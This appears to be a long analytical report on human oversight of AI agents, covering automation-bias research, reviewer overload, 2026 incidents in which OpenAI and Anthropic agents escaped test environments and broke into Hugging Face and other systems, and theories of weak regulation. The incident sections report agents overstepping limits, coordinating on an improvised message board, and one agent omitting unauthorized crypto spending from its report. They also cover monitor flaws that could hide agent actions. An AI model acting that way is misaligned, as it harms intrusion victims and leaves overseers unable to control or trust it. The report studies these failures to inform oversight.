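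Training in the job itself seems to protect people better than training about AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan in which physicians trained in AI could choose whether to consult a language model. Wrong advice still misled them, according to Sánchez's review. In a simulation with breast images, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, misleading output nearly halved the accuracy of early-stage residents on malignant cases. The accuracy of advanced residents who had completed a rotation in breast imaging did not fall. The two groups differed in more than that rotation, so the comparison cannot isolate its effect. Warnings about automation bias can also help. *Check the box!* describes a flight-simulator study in which participants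 who learned about the bias and were encouraged to verify the system did better than a control group. Green cites other work in which the bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions, so warnings may reduce it without removing it.

Authority to refuse is necessary but not sufficient, since all of Anthropic's testers had it. People use that authority better when they are accountable for the result. In flight simulations, making participants responsible for overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions could reduce automation bias. Green worries that agencies will hold frontline staff responsible for errors that come from the algorithm's design, which the staff cannot change. He also cites a more encouraging case in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

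The most promising of these conditions is access to information that does not come from the machine. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research finding that people rely less on wrong advice when they must decide for themselves before seeing it. Explanations help when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone, but when checking is hard, they can make a wrong answer more persuasive. A second supervisor does not necessarily provide independent information. In one flight-simulator study, crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone, presumably because everyone was looking at the same instruments.

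Green proposes requiring agencies to publish evidence that their planned form of human oversight works, and to get public approval, before they use an algorithm for important decisions. This rule is sensible because the experiments disagree too much for anyone to predict whether a particular arrangement will work.

### When the work outruns the reviewers

Even a good reviewer can read only a limited amount in a day. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company with several hundred engineers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes into the product.

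The company reached its goal after ten months. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share that humans reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that human reviewers commented on fell from about 39% to 21%, while they still approved about half without comment. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

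By April 2026, nearly a third of the changes went through without review by a human colleague of the code's author, though the company could still have refused any of them. The company did not obviously suffer, since the share of changes that engineers later reversed stayed flat, as did the rate of follow-up fixes. Perhaps such reviews had never caught much. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects and problems that appear only when someone has to maintain the code, and they studied a single company with no limits on its AI budget.

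The volume of work seems to matter more than whether AI helped write it. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and found that humans were about as likely to review those written with AI as those written without it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) makes a similar comparison using open-source projects from 224 organizations. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with such traces, but the gap disappeared after the researchers weighted the results by contributor.

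### A base-rate example

Reviewing is even harder when harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent takes one million actions, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful, and a reviewer catches 80% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. That reviewer would be doing far better than Anthropic's testers did.

- Harmful actions: 100, of which the reviewer catches 80 and misses 20.
- Harmless actions: 999,900, of which the reviewer wrongly flags 9,999.
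- Share of alarms that are real: 80 ÷ (80 + 9,999), or about one in 126.

At ten minutes each, investigating the 10,079 alarms would take about 1,680 hours, or 42 working weeks. Few people would stay attentive through 125 false alarms for each real one. Someone who approved every action without reading it would be right 99.99% of the time but would let all 100 harmful actions through.

Catching more of the harmful actions would barely change these odds. Even if the reviewer caught all 100, only one alarm in 101 would be real. Cutting false flags from 1% to 0.1% would help far more, since about one alarm in 13 or 14 would then be real. The alarms could also go to a second reviewer with the same error rates. If the second reviewer judged independently, 64 real alarms and about 100 false ones would remain, but missed harmful actions would rise from 20 to 36. If the second reviewer deferred to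 the first, most of the false alarms would remain.

The best improvement is to review fewer actions. Suppose a rule could set aside 990,000 actions that cannot do serious damage, leaving 10,000 that include all the harmful ones. The same reviewer would then raise 80 true alarms and 99 false ones. This works only if the rule sorts correctly, because no person will review a harmful action that it classes as safe.

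### What laboratory tasks leave out

Many experiments recruit people who have no stake in the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. All four studies without it had experts working in their own field, while five of the nine with it used paid online workers on tasks such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts in a well-designed routine may therefore supervise much better than the averages suggest. In a Swedish breast-screening trial with about 106,000 women, which Sánchez reviews, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading, and their reading workload fell by 44%. The trial shows that the arrangement worked overall, but not how often the radiologists would have caught a serious AI error.

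A short experiment also cannot show how supervisors change over months or years. Sánchez describes a before-and-after study of colonoscopy in which the rate at which doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. This is only one study, and something else may have caused the drop. If AI did cause it, even experienced doctors can lose some of the skill they would need if the AI were shut down.

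Very capable systems are the hardest case to study. An experimenter who plants an error has to know the right answer, which limits the experiments to problems that people can already solve. In Anthropic's study, a supervisor could find the dangerous command by reading the screen. A supervisor of a more capable agent may face thousands of steps that each look reasonable, in a field where the agent knows more than she does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reading the finished work will not reliably reveal what went wrong. She would therefore have to follow the agent while it runs, which is too fast for any human reviewer.

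## What the 2026 incidents showed about control in practice

The staff of an AI company are better placed than anyone to monitor its agents as they run, because they have the logs, the alarms and the authority to end a test at any moment. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' systems without being told to. In several cases, the staff noticed late, or noticed and let the agents continue.

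### The breach of Hugging Face

To measure how well its models could attack computer systems, OpenAI ran agents with reduced safeguards in an environment meant to be closed off from the internet. The agents got out and, in July, broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

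OpenAI's staff had received earlier warnings. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an internal team saw forbidden internet access in late May, more than six weeks before the breach. The team also saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised among themselves. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm about network scanning inside the research environment. The staff on call traced the activity to the hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. Alarms are hard to interpret in such a test because the agents are supposed to be attacking something.

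The agents' activity continued until it knocked an internal service offline late on 4 July. Responders then found that someone or something had begun taking over the service on 26 June and had gained administrator control. They shut the service down, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the weaknesses they had found. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

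OpenAI could have stopped the tests at any point in those weeks, but the people who knew about the agents' behaviour were often not the people who could have acted on it. OpenAI concedes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered.

Agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. The company's investigators later recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents averaged roughly one action every 20 to 25 seconds, day and night, too fast for any human reviewer to keep up. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack by itself. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach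 of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. It discovered its part in the attack separately, after agents in its tests took over more of OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July and set off an alarm. Investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face about them. By the end of 20 July, both companies could see that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

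OpenAI was partly lucky to discover the attack on Hugging Face when it did. The company says the activity that set off the alarm played no part in the attack. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone that weekend, the company might have found out later. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI, since its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems, but only OpenAI could stop them from running, and OpenAI took another week to start. It halted the hacking tests on 20 July, reported that all work with the main model's family was shut down by 23 July, and ended training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July, it found and shut down a version it had missed. A company can shut a model down quickly only if it knows where every copy is running.

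### How long the other cases took

The Hugging Face breach came to light faster than some of the others.

| Incident | Access began | What followed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models enter three organizations' systems | From April | Public disclosure on 30 July | Three to four months |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | Government informed on 10 September | 84 days |
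| OpenAI agents take over an internal service | 26 June | Takeover found and service shut down on 5 July | 9 days |
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | 11 July | OpenAI's alarm on 19 July; Hugging Face informed on 20 July; OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July | 8, 9 and 10 days |
| OpenAI agent reaches the internet during training | 20 September | Alarm within minutes; staff intervene about two hours later | About two hours |

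Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, so the 84-day delay matters more than it would for a site with no private data. Until the Australian government knew about the intrusion, it could not check whether anyone's records had leaked or warn the people affected. OpenAI may not have known either for part of that time, because it began a broad review of its agents' past activity only after the July breach. If so, the delay was more a failure of detection than of honesty, but the government was still uninformed.

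Anthropic disclosed its breaches nine days after OpenAI's announcement. Its models had entered the systems of three real organizations during tests, as Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records* also notes. The tests reached real targets because Anthropic had set them up wrongly. The earliest case was in April.

In September, an OpenAI agent used a configuration error during a training run to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. California, which sued OpenAI in November, alleges that the company detected this within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. In August, OpenAI had introduced a 30-minute rule for pausing runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The two-hour delay means the rule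 either did not cover this run or did not work.

NDTV dates this to 2 September, but according to OpenAI's post, as The Tribune quotes it, training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. By that account, the pause began on 20 September, the date California gives for the escape. The 2 September date is probably a typing error.

More cases came out in October. *OpenAI Models Hacked Data Portals, Raided a Crypto Wallet to Finish Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) describes OpenAI models that were supposed to look up public data but instead broke into live systems and copied non-public records. Another agent needed funds for a coding task and spent test cryptocurrency from a stranger's wallet without permission. The owner lost little because test currency has no real value. More seriously, as *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) explains, the agent left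 the spending out of its report, so a supervisor who read only the report would have had no reason to object.

### What the companies stopped, and how they restarted

OpenAI announced its first long pause on 18 August. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on the latest models it intended to release. It used the time to strengthen its test environments and extend its monitoring. Other research and product work continued. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it ran smaller ones, saying it wanted to check its safeguards and gather "more evidence of alignment" before going ahead. Alignment means that a model does what its developers intend. The large run began on 28 August, 23 days before the September escape.

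The new monitoring is expensive. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, or one extra server for every five that run agents. Fortune (2026) reports outside estimates of $4 million to $15 million for investigating the hack. The investigation is a one-time expense, but the monitoring costs more as training grows, so managers will be tempted to cut it after a few months without an incident. OpenAI also moved about a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August, according to an unnamed source in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. The same article says that employees had raised security concerns with the company's executives and board.

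The September pause was broader. It covered training, evaluation and tool use for OpenAI's most capable models, and the company said it would resume once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place. It then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. OpenAI says the agents escaped their closed environments and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. It says it fixed these flaws, barred internet access for frontier training and improved its shutdown systems before restarting.

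In its summary of these tests, OpenAI said only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Routes that take more effort may still exist, as may easy ones that the monitors would notice. Monitoring would protect against the easy routes only if it led to a quick stop, which it had not done on 20 September.

Nobody outside OpenAI had to approve the restart, and the public learned of it three weeks later. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had published findings from their own review of OpenAI's monitoring. The review found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the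 monitors. OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had since fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

The review also shows that monitoring was incomplete. METR and Redwood estimated that only 75% to 94% of the internal agent traffic from OpenAI's more powerful models was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. At the low end, the monitors could not have seen a quarter of this traffic. These figures describe the system on 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding it, so coverage was probably better by October, though only OpenAI could say how much better.

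The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved a new version of its Astra model, planned for release in October, because the model sometimes exceeded its permissions in internal tests. Of all the stops, this may be the best evidence of restraint, since a company that shelves a release loses customers as well as time. The decision also came before the model could do harm in public use.

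Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It announced this on 31 August. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compared the pause with OpenAI's.

### Tests, internal use and products

As far as is known, these failures all happened while companies were testing or training models, before any customer was involved. OpenAI says the July breach did not affect its products or its customers' data, and that the safeguards in its products would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. The claim about safeguards is plausible, since OpenAI had deliberately run the test without some of them. But it is the company's own assessment, and METR and Redwood found a way for its Codex coding agents, in principle, to have bypassed their restrictions and acted with all of a user's permissions.

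A failure in a test is in one respect harder to catch than a failure in a product, because a model in a test has no users to notice and complain if it deletes files or spends money without permission. If the developer's alarms fail, the next person who could notice is the victim, who may have no idea that an AI company is involved. Hugging Face had skilled security staff and still could not tell whose agents it was dealing with. A small charity or a local council might not have noticed the intrusion.

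Between testing and release, companies let their own employees use a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where control worked much better at this stage. A model built for long tasks took unwanted actions that earlier tests had not predicted. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more ways to see and control what the model was doing. It then restored access for a limited group. The employees were doing real work with the model, so they had reason to watch what it did. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it connected its agents to Hugging Face.

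### What the public record leaves out

Most of what is known about these incidents comes from the companies. OpenAI released details in stages. Nine days after OpenAI's first announcement, *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that the agents had also accessed four other services. By late October, the company had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

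California says in its lawsuit that OpenAI told state investigators of more than 80 occasions when it had lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public by 16 November. No court had tested these claims, but if they are correct, the public knew of about a third of the incidents at most. Many of the others may have been minor, since a loss of control need not involve a successful attack on anyone, but outsiders can't tell without the details.

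Near misses are even harder to count. If an agent tries to leave its test environment and fails, no victim reports it, and the company may never look through the logs. Yet these attempts would be the best early warning. In May, an OpenAI agent that could not complete its task tried and failed to get internet access. The public heard about it only because other agents later succeeded.

The record is also a poor guide to which company is safest. Suppose two companies each lose control of their agents 80 times. If one searches its logs thoroughly, finds all 80 incidents and publishes 27, while the other barely searches, finds five and publishes all five, the second will look safer. OpenAI has a longer public list than its rivals partly because it searched for incidents. Rules or news coverage that simply penalized the company with the longest list would discourage companies from searching.

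Reports from other companies can help. In October, the AI company Cohere said that an Alibaba model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a closed test, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Cohere competes with Alibaba, so its claim also needs checking.

### Whether the companies kept control

The companies can fairly say that they stopped their systems. OpenAI's staff were able to shut the models down once they decided to, although they overlooked one version for a few days. The company gave up weeks of training in a competitive market, though no law required it to. This is some evidence against the view that commercial pressure makes it impossible for a company to stop.

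But outsiders depended almost entirely on what the companies chose to disclose. The Australian government could not protect a portal when it did not know that an agent had entered it. Nobody outside OpenAI could object to the October restart before it happened. The companies' managers had control in 2026 but used it late, and governments had hardly any.

Outside evaluators have reduced this dependence somewhat. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for the review, which ran from 21 July to 11 August, and both had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from it, and the evaluators could not disclose on their own what had been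 removed. Another pilot in November brought in Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce alongside METR. Apollo was to look for signs that models were sabotaging their developers' work, but Inc. Russia reports that it could examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI could still withhold material. Evaluators restricted in this way may miss problems in training runs outside the agreed scope.

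State officials have tried to compel disclosure instead. A group of Republican attorneys general demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the July breach and of earlier intrusions. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company in September. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri pointed to the technical report, the independent report the company had commissioned and the organizations it had notified. He said the suit singled out one company over a problem that every major developer has found.

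Pusateri is right that the problem is not unique to OpenAI, and the company has published more about the July breach than the law required. That does not answer the complaint about the other incidents, because a detailed account of one breach reveals little about 50 that remain private.

The penalties California seeks, $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, are unlikely to change much by themselves. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, far less than the estimated cost of investigating the Hugging Face breach. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. California also wants an injunction, which could matter more because it would let a judge set terms for how OpenAI tests its models, something the company had until then decided itself.

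## Theories of why political will falls behind technical progress

Governments still had little control over advanced AI systems when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, more than five years after the European Commission proposed its AI Act. Theories differ on whether the cause is slow institutions or the incentives of the people in them. A faster legislature would help if lawmakers are willing but slow, though it would change little if they gain from doing nothing.

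### The pacing problem

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the rules that govern it. Legal scholars usually describe technology speeding up while legislatures deadlock, agencies follow ever longer procedures and courts take years to decide a case. In 2008, opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop its launch because they feared it could destroy the Earth. The court refused to delay the launch, and a spokesperson said a full decision could take several years.

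Technology Liberation Front (2018), a technology policy blog, adds a social cause. People quickly get used to new tools and expect better ones soon, so a legislator who slows down a popular product risks annoying its users.

The gap can be estimated as the number of times a capability doubles while a law is in preparation, which is the time the law takes divided by the doubling time. The usual measure for AI is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In METR's first series, from 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

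- The EU AI Act took about 63 months from proposal to enforcement powers over general-purpose models. 63 ÷ 7 = 9 doublings, a 512-fold increase.
- California's SB 53 took about 12 months from introduction to taking effect. 12 ÷ 7 ≈ 1.7 doublings, a 3.3-fold increase.

A doubling every seven months is probably too slow for the California case. METR (2026) published new estimates in January 2026 from a larger set of tasks, with a doubling every 131 days for models since 2023 and every 89 days for models since 2024. The 89-day rate fits better because California's legislature passed SB 53 in 2025, and that rate gives about four doublings, or a 17-fold increase. SB 53 followed a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and counting from that bill's introduction would nearly double the time.

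The doubling time may also shrink while a law is pending. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Growth that depends on spending will slow when investors become unwilling to spend more, whereas AI that speeds up its own development could keep shortening the time lawmakers have to act.

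If the pacing problem is the main cause of weak control, laws that take longer to pass should fit the technology worse when they arrive. A law that still works after many doublings would count against the theory. The AI Act's computing threshold for systemic risk may go out of date, since developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. But the Act also lets the Commission order a dangerous model off the market, and that power is useful however capable the model is. Nine doublings therefore measure how much the technology changed, and the law may have aged much less.

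### Doubts about the doubling measure

The 512-fold figure does not mean that AI became 512 times as useful. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) explains that a time horizon is not the length of time an AI can work alone, and that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the work AI can take over, because the remaining failures may be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

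The data on long tasks are also thin. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the January set would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In a March note, METR (2026) estimates that the choice of tasks often shifts a model's horizon by a factor of two in either direction.

Errors like these matter less for the calculation, which uses only the rate of growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, even though a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

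Benchmarks may also be a poor guide to real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that, in METR's original results, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, which are closer to what engineers do. Naam estimates that AI can complete tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% success. Extrapolations from benchmarks give figures 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so at four months each it would delay the problem by 20 months. Naam also claims that between June and October, the length of real tasks AI could complete at OpenAI grew much more slowly than the charts predicted, which is a bigger problem for this calculation than the gap itself.

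OpenAI's own figures show rapid change. Its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The company cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. But even if only part of the improvement is real, a law that takes five years to pass will take effect under very different conditions.

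### Collingridge's dilemma

Even a fast legislature would have to know what to regulate. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that control is easiest when a technology is young, but that at that stage "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify it (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By the time the harms are apparent, people and businesses have organized themselves around the technology, like the 300 hospitals that can no longer sort emergency patients without a model, and control has become costly and slow.

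This theory predicts that officials will lack evidence early and power later. The many cases in which officials controlled a new technology in time count against it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews some forty years of experience and concludes that the dilemma is real but less disabling than Collingridge thought. Regulators did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, when they could build precautions into equipment and routines, and when the risk came from research that public funders could halt. They did worse with newly discovered kinds of harm, harms that depend on how people behave, and technologies defined so loosely that one name covers many different activities. The article puts AI in this last group.

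That classification is too broad for this question. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network causes a familiar kind of harm, and the largest models run in data centres belonging to a small number of companies. The article found that a similar concentration made nuclear power easier to control. But private investors pay for most frontier research, so no public funder can halt it. AI's effects on work or elections depend on what millions of people do with it. The dilemma should therefore be much less of an obstacle to rules on rogue agents than to rules on AI's wider effects.

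Companies face the knowledge problem too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the internal evidence as open to several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic remained unsure how to read it. Officials are unlikely to interpret such evidence neutrally. The UCLA article recounts Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters's argument that when nobody knows how many fish can safely be caught, political pressure favours the optimistic estimate, and overfishing follows despite laws against it. A government that wants economic growth from AI has the same reason to prefer the reassuring interpretation.

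Collingridge proposed that society make late control easier by keeping several technical options open, preferring decisions that it can correct, and favouring many small units over a few very large ones. A hospital could follow this advice by keeping a second supplier and letting nurses sort patients by hand one day a week.

### Concentrated gains and scattered costs

Once a technology has spread, the people who profit from it will resist control. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why a few of them can defeat a much larger number of people who would benefit from a rule. He observed that people enjoy a common benefit whether or not they helped to win it, so each member of a large group has a reason to leave the work to others, but one member of a small group may gain enough to pay for a whole campaign alone.

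Suppose a safety rule would be worth $10 a year to each of 100 million households and would cost five AI companies $100 million a year each. It would bring $1 billion in benefits a year and cost $500 million. But each company could sensibly spend tens of millions of dollars to stop the rule, while most households would never hear of it and none would spend more than $10 to support it.

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) added that an industry may want regulation, because established companies can shape the rules to keep competitors out. Regulatory capture is the usual term for officials coming to serve the industry they are supposed to control. If Olson and Stigler are right, we should expect AI companies to lobby far more than the people their products affect, and the laws that pass to be the ones that cost large developers least.

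*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives some support to this account through interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how the industry influences policy. Fifteen described companies shaping which issues reach the agenda, 13 described direct advocacy, and 10 described influence through academic research. The experts mainly worried that regulatory capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favour some goals over others. The interviews don't show how often companies succeeded or what would have happened without their influence.

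Legislatures do pass some laws that impose heavy costs on a few companies for everyone's benefit, which counts against Olson's theory. James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), credits these laws to political entrepreneurs, who adopt a cause and gain votes or reputation from it. A senator who can win an election on AI safety has a reason to act on it even if the 100 million households that would benefit don't hire lobbyists.

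AI companies also disagree with one another. The blogger Zvi reports in *AI #197* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a five-part outline of what AI legislation should include. Olson's theory does not easily explain why a company would ask for limits on itself, but Stigler's can, since a rich developer can afford compliance better than a new one. A good test of this explanation would be whether a company keeps supporting a rule after learning that the rule would restrict it more than its rivals.

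### Races between companies and between states

A company that wants to slow down still has to consider what its rivals will do. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each pause or race. Each cell shows A's payoff first and B's second, and higher is better.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each choose whether to pause or race. If B pauses, A gets a payoff of 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by pausing together. This situation, called the prisoner's dilemma, can arise even when developers fully understand the danger.

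A penalty for racing can make pausing the better choice for both sides. With a penalty of *p*, a lone racer gets 4 − *p*, and two racers get 2 − *p* each. Pausing beats racing against a rival who pauses if 3 > 4 − *p*, and against a rival who races if 1 > 2 − *p*. Both are true when *p* > 1. This assumes that the authorities catch every violation. If they catch only one in four, the expected penalty is *p*/4, so *p* must be greater than 4. A government that can't see what happens inside data centres would therefore need much harsher penalties.

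Developers can also sustain a pause if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose each developer pauses until the other races, and then races in every later round. A developer that breaks the pause gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in each later round. Keeping the pause is better if, after each round, the chance of another is greater than 50%. A developer who thinks that the first superintelligence will end the competition doesn't expect another round, so the threat of later racing has no effect.

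*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race in which teams can cut safety precautions to finish sooner. More teams and more hostility between them can raise the danger. Better information about everyone's progress can also raise it, because a team that knows it is slightly behind may take more risks. Publishing capability measurements could therefore make some races more dangerous.

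Information can help in an assurance game, where each side prefers to pause if it is sure that the other will. The table would describe such a game if the lone racer's payoff were 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because an unsafe model would also harm its maker. A developer would still do better to race if its rival races (2 rather than 1), but it would now do better to pause if its rival pauses (3 rather than 2.5). Each developer will pause if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do so. Inspections could give them that confidence without any penalty for racing.

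It is hard to tell whether AI developers are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a voluntary global slowdown, according to The Indian Express. Companies in an assurance game would do that, but companies in a prisoner's dilemma might too, because each would like its rivals to pause. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are better evidence that racing is not always a company's best choice, but they were short and followed the company's own security failures. A long pause by a leading developer with no recent accident would be strong evidence against the prisoner's dilemma.

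Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with Amodei's call. Nvidia doesn't fit into the table, because it sells chips to many of the developers and gains when they all race. Trump is worried about China, and a pause that suited every American company could still fail between the United States and China. No legislature can penalize a foreign government, so the assurance game is the more hopeful model there, provided each side can check what the other is doing.

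### How an issue reaches the agenda

Legislators who favour a law may never get to vote on it, because a legislature can deal with only a few matters at once. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which draws on interviews with people in health and transport policy in Washington, describes three mostly separate streams. These are problems that demand attention, proposals that specialists have worked out, and political conditions, such as the national mood and who won the last election. Laws become possible when someone brings the three together during a brief opening.

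The AI Kill Switch Act partly fits this pattern. Its sponsors had a text ready when the Hugging Face breach became news, but the bill was still in committee four months later. In Kingdon's terms, the political conditions were not yet right. The same could be said of any bill that fails, so the theory is hard to refute. A more testable version predicts that most laws passed soon after a crisis were drafted before it.

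Public attention may fade before a law can pass. *Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes a five-stage cycle of attention. At first only experts worry about a problem. A dramatic event then alarms the public, who are confident that someone can solve it. People gradually realize what they would have to give up for a solution, and most of them lose interest. The issue then receives little attention, although programmes created at the peak often survive. If public attention to AI lasts two years and a law takes five, legislators will have to finish the law after most voters have stopped paying attention.

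Steadily growing concern over many years would be evidence against Downs's theory. He expected the cycle mainly for problems that most people do not suffer from directly, so concern about AI could last if many voters lose jobs or have their savings stolen. Concern about agents breaking into companies' servers seems much more likely to fade.

Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) studies the "focusing events" that start such cycles. These events are sudden, rare and harmful, and the public and officials learn of them at about the same time. Organized groups must also be ready to use them. The break-ins of 2026 met these conditions only partly. Nobody is known to have died, and officials and the public learned of some break-ins only months later. When a company discloses incidents over several months, even for good reasons, the public sees a series of smaller news stories instead of what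 could have been one large shock.

Laws can also pass without a disaster. California enacted SB 53 almost ten months before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. This is consistent with Birkland's theory, because he claims that focusing events make action more likely, not that they are necessary.

### When states and firms need people less

Citizens who are slow to demand control over AI might still get it later, as long as they keep some power over their governments. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that they could lose that power without any sudden takeover. States and companies need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers, which gives them a reason apart from elections to look after people's interests. That reason weakens as AI does more of the work. Meanwhile, the owners of AI become richer and can spend more on influencing governments, which may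 then adopt rules that favour further automation. Nobody has to intend this result, because each company that replaces its staff is only trying to cut costs.

Suppose taxes on wages provide half of a government's revenue. A general strike then threatens half of that revenue. If taxes on AI companies come to provide nearly all of its revenue and taxes on wages only 5%, the same strike threatens only that 5%. The government may still listen to the strikers, but it has less to lose by ignoring them.

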